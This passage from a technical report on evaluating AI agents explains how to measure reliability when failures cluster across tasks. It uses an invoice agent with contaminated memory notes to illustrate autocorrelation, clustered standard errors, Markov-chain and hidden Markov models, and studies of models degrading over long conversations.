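| Gemini 2.0 Flash, original wording | 96.9% | 155 of 160 |
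| Gemini 2.0 Flash, heaviest rewording | 88.1% | 141 of 160 |
| GPT-4o, original wording | 95.0% | 152 of 160 |
| GPT-4o, heaviest rewording | 88.8% | 142 of 160 |
| Timeouts only | 98.8% | 79 of 80 |
| Incomplete replies only | 97.5% | 78 of 80 |
| Mixed faults | 96.3% | 77 of 80 |
| Rate limits only | 93.8% | 75 of 80 |

The effect of rewording appears in both models, although the runs repeat the same 20 tasks and so are weaker evidence than runs of 160 separate tasks would be. The evidence about faults is weaker still. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the results under rate limits and mixed faults differ by only two runs in 80. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70 to 80% in production when a benchmark reports 90%, a bigger drop than rewording caused in these results.

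The program's main limitation for sequences of tasks is that it draws each fault independently. Suppose every fault is a timeout and the agent tries each call up to three times. If 17.5% of calls time out independently, all three attempts fail about 0.5% of the time. If the same share of calls time out because of outages that last 20 calls on average, all three fail about 16% of the time. After such a failure, the next few tasks would probably fail too. The assessor can simulate these outages with a two-state chain that controls how long the tool stays down, just as the usage chain controls how long a user keeps debugging.

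Rate limits need different treatment from random faults because the agent's own requests use up the quota. If the accounting system allows 100 requests an hour and each invoice takes six, the agent runs out during the 17th invoice. A test that adds random faults to each call, or resets the quota before every invoice, would not reproduce this. Stale data is harder to notice because the reply looks normal and contains no error message.

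### What each record must contain

Most of the later analysis depends on details that nobody can reconstruct after the run. Zhao recommends recording the order of the tasks, the limits of each conversation, the reset rules, and identifiers for shared users and services. An agent that uses memory and tools needs a fuller record.

| What to record | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Session, position of each task, and time | Testing whether one outcome affects the next, or whether failures become more common as the session goes on |
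| Every reset, and which parts of the state it restored | Telling where one independent session ends and another begins, or measuring what a reset achieves |
| Memory contents, or a hash of them, before and after each task | Linking a failure to a change in the notes |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Separating the effect of an update from the effect of the agent's own history |
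| Tool replies, errors and retries | Telling an outage or stale data from a mistake by the agent |
| Kind of task, and how the assessor selected it | Reweighting the results to match real use |
| Outcome of every task, including those after the first failure | Measuring how long a bad spell lasts |
| Who or what judged the outcome, and by which rules | Telling a change in the agent from a change in the judge |
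| Whether the run was cut off, and why | Separating unfinished runs from short ones that ended normally |

The last item is easy to overlook. If difficult sessions tend to reach the time limit, most of the late tasks will come from easy sessions, and the agent will seem to improve as it works.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and in practice any change to a file produces a different one. Hashes take up little space and let a company keep sensitive supplier details out of its test records. They show that the notes changed between the sixth invoice and the seventh, but not what changed. Nobody can restore the notes from a hash, so rerunning the seventh invoice from the same starting point requires a full copy of them.

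## Testing whether outcomes depend on one another

With the outcomes recorded in order, an assessor can compare how often the agent fails right after a failure with how often it fails right after a success. Suppose the invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices in one session. The table shows the expected results, with rounded counts.

| Previous invoice | Invoices | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
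| Failed | 167 | 49 | 29.5% |
| Succeeded | 1,833 | 118 | 6.4% |
| All | 2,000 | 167 | 8.3% |

The two rates differ because 80% of failures happen when the agent is using contaminated notes. The notes may change before the next invoice, so the chance that they are contaminated then is lower, at 72.4%. The chance of a second failure is therefore 0.724 × 0.40 + 0.276 × 0.02, or 29.5%. After a success, the chance that the notes are contaminated at the next invoice is 11.6%, and the same calculation gives a 6.4% chance of failure.

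If the outcomes were independent, about 14 of the 167 invoices after a failure would have failed. The actual number was 49, which is far too many to be chance. A shorter record gives weaker evidence. In 100 invoices, the agent would fail about eight times, and two or three of those failures would be immediately followed by another. But independent outcomes with the same failure rate would also produce two or more such pairs about 16% of the time.

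To measure how surprising a record is, the assessor can shuffle the outcomes a few thousand times and count the pairs of successive failures in each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles have at least as many pairs as the real record, chance is a poor explanation. The assessor should count only pairs within a session, since a full reset separates the last invoice of one session from the first of the next.

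### Autocorrelation and the effective sample size

The effect of bad notes can last for many invoices. Autocorrelation measures this by correlating each outcome with the one k places later, where k is called the lag. At lag 1, in a long and steady record, it equals the difference between the two failure rates above, 0.295 − 0.064 = 0.231. For the invoice agent, the value at lag k is

ρₖ = 0.2625 × 0.88ᵏ

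The 0.88 is the chance that clean notes stay clean (0.98) minus the chance that contaminated notes become clean (0.10). It determines how slowly the influence of the notes' current condition fades. The 0.2625 is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from the condition of the notes. Autocorrelation falls to 0.14 at lag 5, 0.07 at lag 10 and 0.02 at lag 20. An autocorrelation estimated from 2,000 independent outcomes would usually fall within 0.044 of zero, so the assessor could not tell the value at lag 20 from noise.

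These correlations make the average failure rate less certain. The variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of outcomes. In a long record there are nearly n pairs at each lag, and each pair counts twice. If p is the failure rate, then

variance of the average ≈ p(1 − p)/n × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

The part in brackets is the variance inflation. The powers of 0.88 add up to 0.88/0.12, or 7.33, so the inflation is 1 + 2 × 0.2625 × 7.33 = 4.85. Dividing 2,000 by 4.85 gives an effective sample size of about 412, meaning that the 2,000 invoices tell us as much about the failure rate as 412 independent ones would. The correct 95% interval runs from 5.7% to 11.0%, whereas one that assumes independence would run from 7.1% to 9.5%. Zhao warns in general terms that 2,000 dependent observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials, and in this example a fairly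 mild memory problem is enough to cause such a loss.

An assessor who looks only at lag 1 will miss most of the dependence. Assuming that the correlation is multiplied by 0.231 at every further step gives an inflation of 1.6 and an effective sample size of about 1,250, which is three times too high. The actual correlation starts low because even contaminated notes usually lead to a correct entry, but it fades slowly because the notes stay contaminated for ten invoices on average.

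Autocorrelation can also be negative. For example, an agent that writes down a useful lesson after each failure may be less likely to fail next time. The uncertainty in the average is then smaller than the value the ordinary formula gives.

### When hard tasks look like bad memory

An agent with no memory could also produce all of these numbers. Suppose such an agent fails on 2% of easy invoices and 40% of hard ones, and the hard ones arrive in batches, perhaps because one supplier sends all its foreign-currency invoices at the end of the month. If an easy invoice is followed by another easy one 98% of the time, and a hard one by another hard one 90% of the time, this agent's record is statistically identical to the first agent's, so no analysis of the successes and failures alone can tell the two agents apart.

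Labelling tasks by kind helps if the labels capture difficulty. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, who ran one benchmark after another, used a statistical model that gives each benchmark its own success rates, so that differences in difficulty between benchmarks are not mistaken for memory. This does not account for similarities between neighbouring tasks within a benchmark. In their sample session, one coding task is to count the connected regions in an image, and the next is to find the centres of mass of such regions. If one of these tasks is hard for an AI model, the other may well be hard too, whether or not they share a conversation.

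To separate the explanations, the assessor has to run the agent again under different conditions.

| What the assessor does | Agent whose notes go bad: failure rate after a failure / after a success | Agent without memory, hard invoices in batches: failure rate after a failure / after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the invoices in their original order, with no reset | 29.5% / 6.4% | 29.5% / 6.4% |
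| Runs them in the original order, restoring clean notes before each | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.5% / 6.4% |
| Runs them in a new random order, with no reset | 29.5% / 6.4% | 8.3% / 8.3% |
| Shuffles the recorded outcomes without running anything | 8.3% / 8.3% | 8.3% / 8.3% |

For the reset comparison, the assessor should use the same invoices in both conditions and run each several times, because an LLM's answers vary. The assessor can save a copy of the agent's state before each invoice in the long session, then process that invoice from both the copy and the clean starting state. Resetting one part of the state at a time also helps locate the problem. For example, if resetting the notes removes the clustering but opening a new session does not, the notes are the likely cause.

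*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends a related comparison for long tasks. The assessor predicts the result of the long run from performance on its separate parts, before seeing the actual result. The paper calls the gap between the two the horizon residual. In the invoice example, the agent succeeds on 98% of invoices with clean notes, so the predicted share of 20-invoice sessions without failures is 67%. The actual share is 49%, which leaves a residual of 18 percentage points. The paper treats the residual as a starting point for further tests, since the gap alone does not show whether the notes, the context or something else caused it.

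Resets can give misleading results when they change more than the assessor intended. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that models improved some of their answers when asked to reconsider them in the same conversation. The paper notes that the models still had the earlier conversation when they received the request, so the experiment cannot show how much the request alone helped. Measuring that would require a new session in which the model receives the original question together with the instruction to check itself.

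Randomising the order before execution breaks up the batches of hard invoices while leaving the agent's memory in place. The assessor should try several random orders, because a single order may still put a few hard invoices together. Tasks that need an earlier result, such as correcting an entry the agent made, cannot be shuffled individually, but the assessor can group them with the tasks they depend on and randomise the order of the groups. A random order differs from real use, so these runs help diagnose dependence but should not replace realistic sequences when estimating the failure rate.

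Shuffling recorded outcomes is a much weaker test than rerunning the tasks. If the agent failed on invoice 12 because of a bad note it wrote during invoice 11, moving that failure to position 3 on a spreadsheet does not show whether it would have failed if invoice 12 had come third. Shuffling destroys the clustering in both columns of the table. It can show that the original order was unlikely to be due to chance, but new runs are needed to tell whether memory was responsible.

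### Experiments with errors placed in the history

Researchers have used controlled histories to test whether language models are affected by their own earlier output. In the running-total exercise described in the first section, Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total. Otherwise, one wrong addition would have made every later total count as wrong, even if the later additions were right. An assessor needs a similar rule for the invoice agent. Without one, a single wrong ledger balance could count as a failure on every later invoice, and the scoring itself would make the outcomes look dependent.

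Over 100 runs, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. When the models didn't have to keep a running total, they could look up or add numbers almost perfectly. Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns improved its accuracy, which is consistent with earlier errors hurting later accuracy. But removing older turns suits this exercise unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck their earlier work had mixed results, partly because rechecking used up context and introduced new mistakes.

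Sinha and colleagues also looked for this effect in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld resembled it, for example because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment because it relies on judgements about failed runs, with no matching runs from a clean history.

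In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions to it. They told the models to check each solution before writing a new one, and sampled 16 answers per question. The table averages the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
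|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The sets contain only 10 to 21 problems each, so the drops of two or three points for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are uncertain. The larger drops also appeared in science, coding and number puzzles, though Cheng and colleagues tested only the open models on these. On most tasks, telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On a puzzle where solutions can be compared as diagrams, attempts made after seeing a wrong solution were closer to it in structure than attempts made without seeing it.

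Qwen3's result seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models were unaffected by earlier errors when they reasoned before answering. But the tasks differ, because a wrong running total has little bearing on how to add the next number, while a wrong proof contains an argument the model may follow. For the invoice agent, the first case is roughly like moving on to another supplier, and the second is like retrying an invoice with the failed attempt still in view. Cheng and colleagues also took the wrong solutions from the three best open models on each task, so a model was often reading another model's mistakes. They chose problems that those models solved only some of the time, where a drop in accuracy is easiest to see.

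*Pigeonholing* found larger effects in commercial models. When the context contained wrong answers, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance in mathematics and 40% in coding. The coding figure comes from 50 problems that each model had already failed once, so it does not estimate the loss on ordinary work. In small open models, accuracy fell by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

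### Experiments with long conversations

Users often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running ten conversations per instruction in each condition, more than 200,000 in total. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete instruction at once.

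A control condition put all the pieces into a single message. Performance was 95.1% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the drop. On database queries, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% with the original instruction, 86.5% with the pieces in one message and 46.0% with the pieces spread over a conversation. Spreading the pieces over a conversation also more than doubled the gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same instruction. Minimizing the models' randomness helped a great deal with single messages but much less in conversation.

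In the spread-out conversations, unlike with the single message, the model has to work with missing information and then has its own earlier guesses in the context. Another condition comes closer to isolating the effect of those guesses. In it, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then succeeded 76.6% of the time, compared with 90.9% when it saw the pieces in one message with no conversation before it. It did worse even though it had extra chances, since a conversation counted as a success if any of its attempts was right.

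This report counts each of these conversations as a single task. The 39% is therefore the drop in performance when one task arrives in pieces, not the drop in an agent's success rate over a session of separate tasks. Laban and colleagues argue that conversations made of separately graded subtasks produce more favourable results.

Asking the same question repeatedly removes differences in difficulty between turns. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* did this with the prompt "Think again", and the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by about 10% over nine turns. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku fell by 7.5% when the prompt included a reworded version of the question. The paper modelled the answers as a Markov chain with two states, correct and incorrect. If a correct answer turns wrong with probability a and a wrong one turns right with probability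 b, accuracy settles at b / (a + b) regardless of where it starts. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, this long-run accuracy was on average about 8% below the accuracy of the first answer. Both models are old. "Think again" may also suggest that the answer was wrong, so the drop may reflect the prompt as well as the history.

### Whether the effects persist in newer models

Laban's team later repeated their experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% in mathematics with smaller models, then recovered 75 to 100% of the loss through extra training. The decline therefore depends a good deal on how developers train a model.

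Other tests also find large differences between models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering. Most became less accurate when a question arrived over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants can use evidence from earlier in a conversation. The leading commercial models were stable, while open models often deteriorated. Two small Qwen3 models partly recovered after the system compacted the conversation, but a larger one kept getting worse. Compaction partly resets the conversation, and its benefit also seems to depend on the model.

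Declines over a conversation are harder to interpret when the questions also change. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored answers to real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-ups may be harder. Only 40 of the 238 conversations reached the sixth question, so the later averages come from an unusual group of conversations. Asking each follow-up in a new session, with the necessary facts restated, would help separate the questions' difficulty from the effect of the conversation.

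Coding has a similar problem. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changing requirements on 542 tasks. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it. Each round adds requirements, so the work gets harder as the conversation gets longer. But losing working features also links the rounds, even if the model reasons as well as before, because the next request starts from the damaged code.

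There is also evidence of very long runs without such decay. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model kept exact intermediate values through 196 dependent tool calls while calculating an MD5 hash. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by sampling individual operations several times and comparing the answers. Checks like these at each step make small errors less likely to enter the history.

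Errors in the context therefore still affect many models, though the resulting loss of accuracy ranges from almost none to most of it. An assessor can't apply a variance inflation figure from any of these papers to another agent.

### Clustered standard errors as a minimum correction

An assessor who only wants an honest margin of error for the average failure rate doesn't need to know what caused the dependence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies a long-established method, clustered standard errors, to language model tests. The assessor groups outcomes that may be related, such as all the invoices in one session, and assumes independence only between groups. If xᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and x̄ is the overall failure rate, then

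standard error² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters of [Σ (xᵢ − x̄) within the cluster]²

The ordinary standard-error formula squares each deviation from the average separately. The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each session before squaring, so it gives a larger standard error when failures are concentrated in a few sessions than when they are spread evenly.

Suppose the assessor runs 100 separate sessions of 20 invoices, each starting with the usual mix of clean and contaminated notes. The ordinary method gives a margin of about ±1.2 percentage points around the failure rate of 8.3%. The clustered method gives about ±2.2 points, without using any information about the notes. The variance is inflated by a factor of 3.4 instead of 4.85 because correlations cannot extend beyond the end of a session.

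The difference can be larger on ordinary benchmarks when each question is run several times. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements these methods, cites Miller's work for clustered standard errors more than three times the usual size. If the standard error is three times as large, 2,000 outcomes carry one-ninth of the information, or as much as about 222 independent outcomes. Starting a new session for every run does not make the runs independent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* did this and still warns that ten answers to one prompt are not fully independent observations. The cluster in that case is the question. If the same questions also recur in every session, the assessor should use a version of the method that clusters by both question and session.

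Clustered standard errors are enough when there are many clusters, the clusters are independent, and the claim is about an average over tasks like those tested. With only a few clusters, the estimated standard error is unreliable and usually too small. The method fails for a single long session because the deviations from the session's average sum to zero, which makes the formula give a standard error of zero.

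The assessor can instead cut a long session into blocks and treat each block as a cluster. For the 2,000-invoice session, blocks of 20 would give an inflation of about 3.4 and blocks of 100 about 4.5, compared with the true 4.85. Short blocks miss more of the correlation between invoices on either side of a boundary, while long blocks leave fewer clusters to compare. It makes sense to try several lengths and see where the estimated inflation levels off.

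A test with no failures also gives a standard error of zero, however few sessions it contains. In that case, the assessor should use the upper bound of roughly 3/N for N independent sessions. Clustering can't correct for an unrealistic task order either, because it widens the interval around the estimate without changing the estimate.

It also does not give the chance of a long run of tasks without a failure, which depends on how the failures cluster as well as on how many there are. To calculate that chance from the outcomes of single tasks, the assessor needs a model of how one task affects the next.

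## Models based on the previous outcome

The simplest model of this kind uses only one fact about the past, which is whether the last task failed. It has two parameters:

- f₀ is the chance that a task fails if the previous task succeeded.
- f₁ is the chance that a task fails if the previous task failed.

One model assumes that a task fails with probability f₀ if the previous task succeeded and f₁ if it failed. The outcomes then form a Markov chain with two states, success and failure. They are independent if f₀ and f₁ are equal, and failures cluster if f₁ is larger.

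An assessor estimates both parameters by counting pairs of neighbouring tasks within a session:

f₀ = failures right after a success / all tasks right after a success

f₁ = failures right after a failure / all tasks right after a failure

The record of 2,000 invoices in the last section gives f₀ = 6.4% and f₁ = 29.5%. For n tasks in a row to succeed, the first must succeed, and then each of the other n − 1 must succeed after a success. Therefore

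n-task reliability = (chance that the first task succeeds) × (1 − f₀)ⁿ⁻¹

The second parameter does not appear directly, because an unbroken run contains no task that follows a failure. It does affect the first factor. In a session that has been going for a long time, the overall failure rate settles at

overall failure rate = f₀ / (f₀ + 1 − f₁)

which is 8.3% for the invoice agent, so the first of the 20 invoices succeeds 91.7% of the time. If every session begins with a reset, the assessor should instead estimate the first factor from the opening tasks of many sessions.

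For 20 invoices, the model gives 0.917 × 0.936¹⁹, or 0.26. Treating the invoices as independent gives 0.917²⁰, or 0.18.

### Why clustering makes unbroken runs more likely

An agent whose failures lead to more failures has a better chance of a perfect session than one whose failures are independent, if both have the same overall failure rate. Twenty invoices contain 1.67 failures on average in either case, so if some sessions have more failures than average, others must have fewer.

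| Failures in 20 invoices | Independent outcomes | Outcomes that depend on the last one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 26.0% |
| One to four | 80.3% | 68.5% |
| Five or more | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Average number | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Clustering makes both very good and very bad sessions more common. The chance that the next three invoices all fail rises about twelvefold, from 0.06% to 0.73%. Clustering helps the company if one error forces it to redo a whole batch, but hurts if its staff can correct an occasional error but not several at once.

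Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, express the two parameters through the overall failure rate p and the correlation ρ between neighbouring outcomes:

f₀ = p(1 − ρ)

f₁ = p + (1 − p)ρ

For a fixed p, a higher ρ lowers f₀ and so lengthens the unbroken runs. At the invoice agent's failure rate, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the chance of 20 successes to 41%, and 0.8 would raise it to 67%.

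Yet the same paper concludes that assuming independence gives results that are too optimistic. The conclusions differ because the comparisons hold different quantities fixed. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi fix f₀ and let f₁ vary, so more clustering means more failures overall. With f₀ at 6.4%, an agent fails on average once every 15.6 invoices if outcomes are independent, and once every 12 if f₁ is 29.5%. The chance of 20 successes in a row is almost the same, at 27% and 26%.

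The right comparison depends on how the assessor got the failure rate. An assessor who counts every failure in a long log knows the overall rate, but will underestimate how often unbroken runs occur if they assume independence. If the assessor instead stops and repairs the agent after each failure, they never observe f₁, and using f₀ as the failure rate for continuous operation will give an estimate that is too optimistic.

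### Failure regions in the input space

The idea that one failure makes another more likely came from experiments on control software. Bishop and Pullen (1988), in *PODS revisited*, studied faults from an experiment in which teams wrote different programs for the same job. Their results cast doubt on the assumption that software fails with a constant probability.

*The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) describes how this work developed. Two of the programs decided when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the researchers drew each set of inputs independently, the times between failures were consistent with a constant failure rate. Even then, about half of the faults behaved differently once a failure had begun, because they corrupted variables that the program carried from one cycle to the next.

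The researchers then made the inputs more realistic by moving each one a small random step in every cycle, since temperatures and pressures change gradually. The average failure rate stayed about the same, but the longer a program had gone without failing, the less likely it was to fail in the next cycle.

To find out why, Bishop plotted the inputs that made each program fail. All 30 faults occupied connected regions. Just after the inputs leave such a region, they are still close to its edge and can easily drift back in, but after many cycles they have usually moved further away. With steps averaging 10% of the input range, the inputs cross the whole range in about 100 cycles, and the chance of failure then levels off well below its average.

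With smaller steps, the inputs stay longer both inside and outside a failure region. If a program typically works for 900 cycles and then fails for 100, halving the step size would make it work for roughly 1,800 and then fail for roughly 200. The failure rate is 10% in both cases, but the wait for the next failure doubles. A short test could easily miss a fault of this size.

A batch of tasks that an agent finds hard, as in the last section's example, acts much like a failure region.

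### From process control to a general model

A control program repeats its calculation many times a second, so the equipment it controls can often survive a few wrong outputs. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, therefore define system failure by the outcomes of several successive runs. For such equipment, the chance of three errors in a row matters more than the chance of one. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, warn that assuming successive inputs are independent can lead to badly wrong predictions of a program's behavior.

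Strigini, one of Bondavalli's co-authors, returned to the problem in *On testing process control software for reliability assessment* (1996). Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues cite it in arguing that assuming independence can produce misleading reliability claims when failures cluster over time or along a path through the inputs.

In the same year, Chen and Mills proposed the two-state chain in *A binary Markov process model for random testing* (1996) as a replacement for the binomial distribution, the standard formula for the number of failures in a set of independent tests. They derived the probability of any given number of failures when each test depends on the one before. The table above compares the two models for 20 invoices. It also shows why a test with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability when failures cluster, since an agent with the same failure rate passes it more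 often than it would if failures were independent.

### Adding the time between failures

The two-state chain counts tasks but does not say how long they take. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi add time with a Markov renewal process. The chain determines whether each run succeeds, and a separate probability distribution determines its length. The average time from one failure to the next is then

mean time between failures = average length of a run / overall failure rate

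With invoices averaging three minutes each, the agent fails every 36 minutes on average. Clustering does not change this average when the overall failure rate is fixed, but it makes the gaps between failures much less even. If run times follow an exponential distribution, the gaps are a mixture of two kinds, with about a quarter averaging three minutes and the rest averaging 47. If outcomes were independent, all the gaps would follow one exponential distribution with an average of 36 minutes.

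The model can also give failed runs a different length. Suppose a successful invoice takes two minutes, while a failed one takes ten because the agent keeps retrying. The agent averages 11 successes per failure, so the average cycle lasts 11 × 2 + 10 = 32 minutes, and the agent spends nearly a third of its time on invoices it gets wrong. In this version, the lengths of neighbouring runs are correlated only if their outcomes are correlated and failures take a different time from successes. A cluster of slow invoices could therefore be an early sign of repeated failures, before anyone has checked the entries.

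Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi also distinguish two ways of measuring useful work, depending on whether a single failure makes the whole mission worthless or every successful run still counts. If the company has to discard any batch of 20 invoices that contains an error, it gets 5.2 usable invoices per batch on average, compared with 18.3 if it discards only the wrong entries.

*Modeling and analysis of correlated software failures of multiple types* (Dai, Xie and Poh, 2005) extends the renewal model to several kinds of failure. For an agent, the extended model could treat crashes and wrong entries separately. Staff restart the agent from a clean state after a crash, but it carries on after a wrong entry, so the two failures would probably affect the next task quite differently.

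### Tests on real programs

These papers were mainly mathematical. *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2009) checked the model against test results from three programs: Indent, which tidies the layout of computer code; GCC, a compiler; and Space, which interprets commands for an aerospace application. The paper used two versions of Space, one with a single fault and one with five.

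| Program | Tests | Failures | Simplest model the data did not reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indent | 152 | 27 | Depends on the last outcome |
| GCC | 2,424 | 158 | Depends on the last three outcomes |
| Space, one fault | 13,555 | 709 | Independence |
| Space, five faults | 13,555 | 2,369 | None of those tested, up to the last three outcomes |

Indent failed 41% of the tests that followed a failure and 13% of those that followed a success. Allowing for this dependence barely changed its estimated failure rate, from 17.8% to 18.0%. But the chance of ten successes in a row rises from 14% under independence to 23% with the two-state chain.

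Predicting GCC's failures required a longer history of outcomes. GCC failed 3.7% of tests that followed three successes and 68% of those that followed three failures. It still failed 11% of tests that followed a failure and then two successes, so the earlier failure remained informative.

The failures clustered because developers had put similar tests next to each other, not because one test's outcome affected the next. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill reran each program's tests in 30 random orders, and every test gave the same result each time. For the version of Space with five faults, the first 10,000 tests were random, and their outcomes were consistent with independence. The other 3,555 had been added to reach rarely used code, and many of them triggered the same faults one after another.

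### Checking whether one outcome is enough

The model assumes that once the last outcome is known, earlier outcomes don't help predict the next one. An assessor can test this by counting the outcomes in groups of three consecutive tasks. If the assumption holds, the failure rate after a success should be the same whether or not the task before that success failed.

The invoice agent does not pass this test. In 2,000 invoices, about 117 follow a failure and then a success. The model predicts seven or eight failures among them, but about 27 occur. When the agent gets an invoice right just after an error, it has often done so by chance while its notes were still wrong.

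Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill made this comparison with a chi-squared test, which shows whether the gaps between predicted and actual counts are larger than chance would explain. If the model fails the test, the assessor can let each outcome depend on the last two or three. Each extra outcome doubles the number of failure probabilities to estimate, and some sequences may rarely occur. For GCC's three-outcome model, 12 of the 32 predicted counts were below five, too many for the chi-squared test to be reliable. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill therefore also measured how much each additional past outcome reduced uncertainty about the next one, and found little gain beyond three.

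A longer history improves the estimate for the invoice agent only slowly:

| Past outcomes used | Failure probabilities to estimate | Chance of 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18% |
| Last one | 2 | 26% |
| Last two | 4 | 33% |
| Last three | 8 | 37% |
| Actual chance in the example | | 42% |

A weakness of the two-state chain is that it gives the agent the same 6.4% chance of failure after any success, whether it was the first in a row or the tenth. In the example, the chance falls to 3.7% after ten successes in a row, because such a run suggests that the notes are clean. Bishop found something similar in the reactor programs, where a long stretch without failure meant that the inputs had probably moved away from those that cause failures.

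More invoices of the same kind would not fix this. If the model were right, 2,000 invoices would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5.3% to 7.5% for f₀, and of 20% to 33% for the chance of 20 successes. The actual chance, 42%, is outside that interval because a confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for a badly chosen model.

### When the model suits an agent

The model works best when a failure is visible and its effect is immediate and brief. For example, if a coding agent leaves a program unable to run, the next request starts from the broken program and is more likely to fail. Once a request succeeds, the program runs again and the earlier failure no longer matters. The last outcome therefore contains nearly everything relevant about the agent's state.

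f₁ can be useful even where the model is too simple to predict long runs. If the invoice company learns of each failure immediately, it could have a person check only the next invoice. That person would review one invoice in 12 and catch about 30% of all the errors. The plan doesn't work if the company discovers errors only in a monthly audit.

The model does badly when an undetected error stays in memory and causes harm much later. For example, an agent might save a wrong tax rule for a supplier that sends every 30th invoice, and then get all of that supplier's invoices wrong and 1% of the others. Its failure rate would be 1.8% right after a failure and 4.4% right after a success. The agent would be repeating the same mistake every 30 invoices, but an assessor who looked only at these two figures might conclude that it recovers well from its mistakes.

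### Adding the difficulty of the task

Autoregressive logistic regression, one of the alternatives that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues compare, keeps the previous outcome but can include other information as well. It predicts the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failure divided by the chance of success:

ln(odds of failure) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the last task failed, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 if this task is hard, otherwise 0)

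Without the last term, this model is equivalent to the two-state chain. For the invoice agent, β₀ is −2.68 and β₁ is 1.81, so a failure multiplies the odds of failing on the next invoice by about six.

The last term helps to separate memory from difficulty. In the last section, the agent without memory receives its hard invoices in batches. If the assessor has labelled those invoices correctly, β₁ falls to zero for this agent, because difficulty explains all the clustering. For the agent with bad notes, β₁ stays at about 1.81. If the labels are poor, some of the effect of difficulty will remain in β₁ and look like memory.

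The assessor can add terms for the position in the session, the kind of task or earlier outcomes. This usually takes fewer parameters than a separate failure rate for every combination. The chance of 20 successes then depends on which tasks arrive and in what order, so the assessor has to calculate it for many realistic sequences and average the results.

The regression can include only recorded variables as terms. If nobody checked whether the notes were clean before each invoice, the assessor has to infer their condition from the pattern of successes and failures.

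## Hidden Markov models for the effect of memory

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a standard tool for that inference. It treats the condition of the notes as a state that the assessor can't see and that changes at random from one task to the next. A success suggests that the notes are clean and a failure suggests that they are contaminated, but neither is proof.

### States, moves and success rates

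An HMM for an agent consists of three sets of probabilities:

- ρₛ is the chance that the first task starts in state s.
- Aₛₛ′ is the chance that an agent in state s for one task is in state s′ for the next. These values form the transition matrix.
- θⱼₛ is the chance that a task of type j succeeds in state s.

For the invoice agent, the transition matrix gives clean notes a 98% chance of staying clean and a 2% chance of becoming contaminated. The agent has a 10% chance of repairing contaminated notes and a 90% chance of leaving them contaminated. Success rates can differ by type of invoice, and the invented rates below average out to the 98% and 60% used so far.

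| Type of invoice | Share of invoices | Success with clean notes | Success with contaminated notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 80% | 99% | 70% |
| Foreign currency | 20% | 94% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 98% | 60% |

If each invoice is drawn at random from this mix, independently of the condition of the notes, the assessor needs only the last row to forecast a mixed session. The separate rows show where bad notes do the most damage.

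### The chance of n successes in a row

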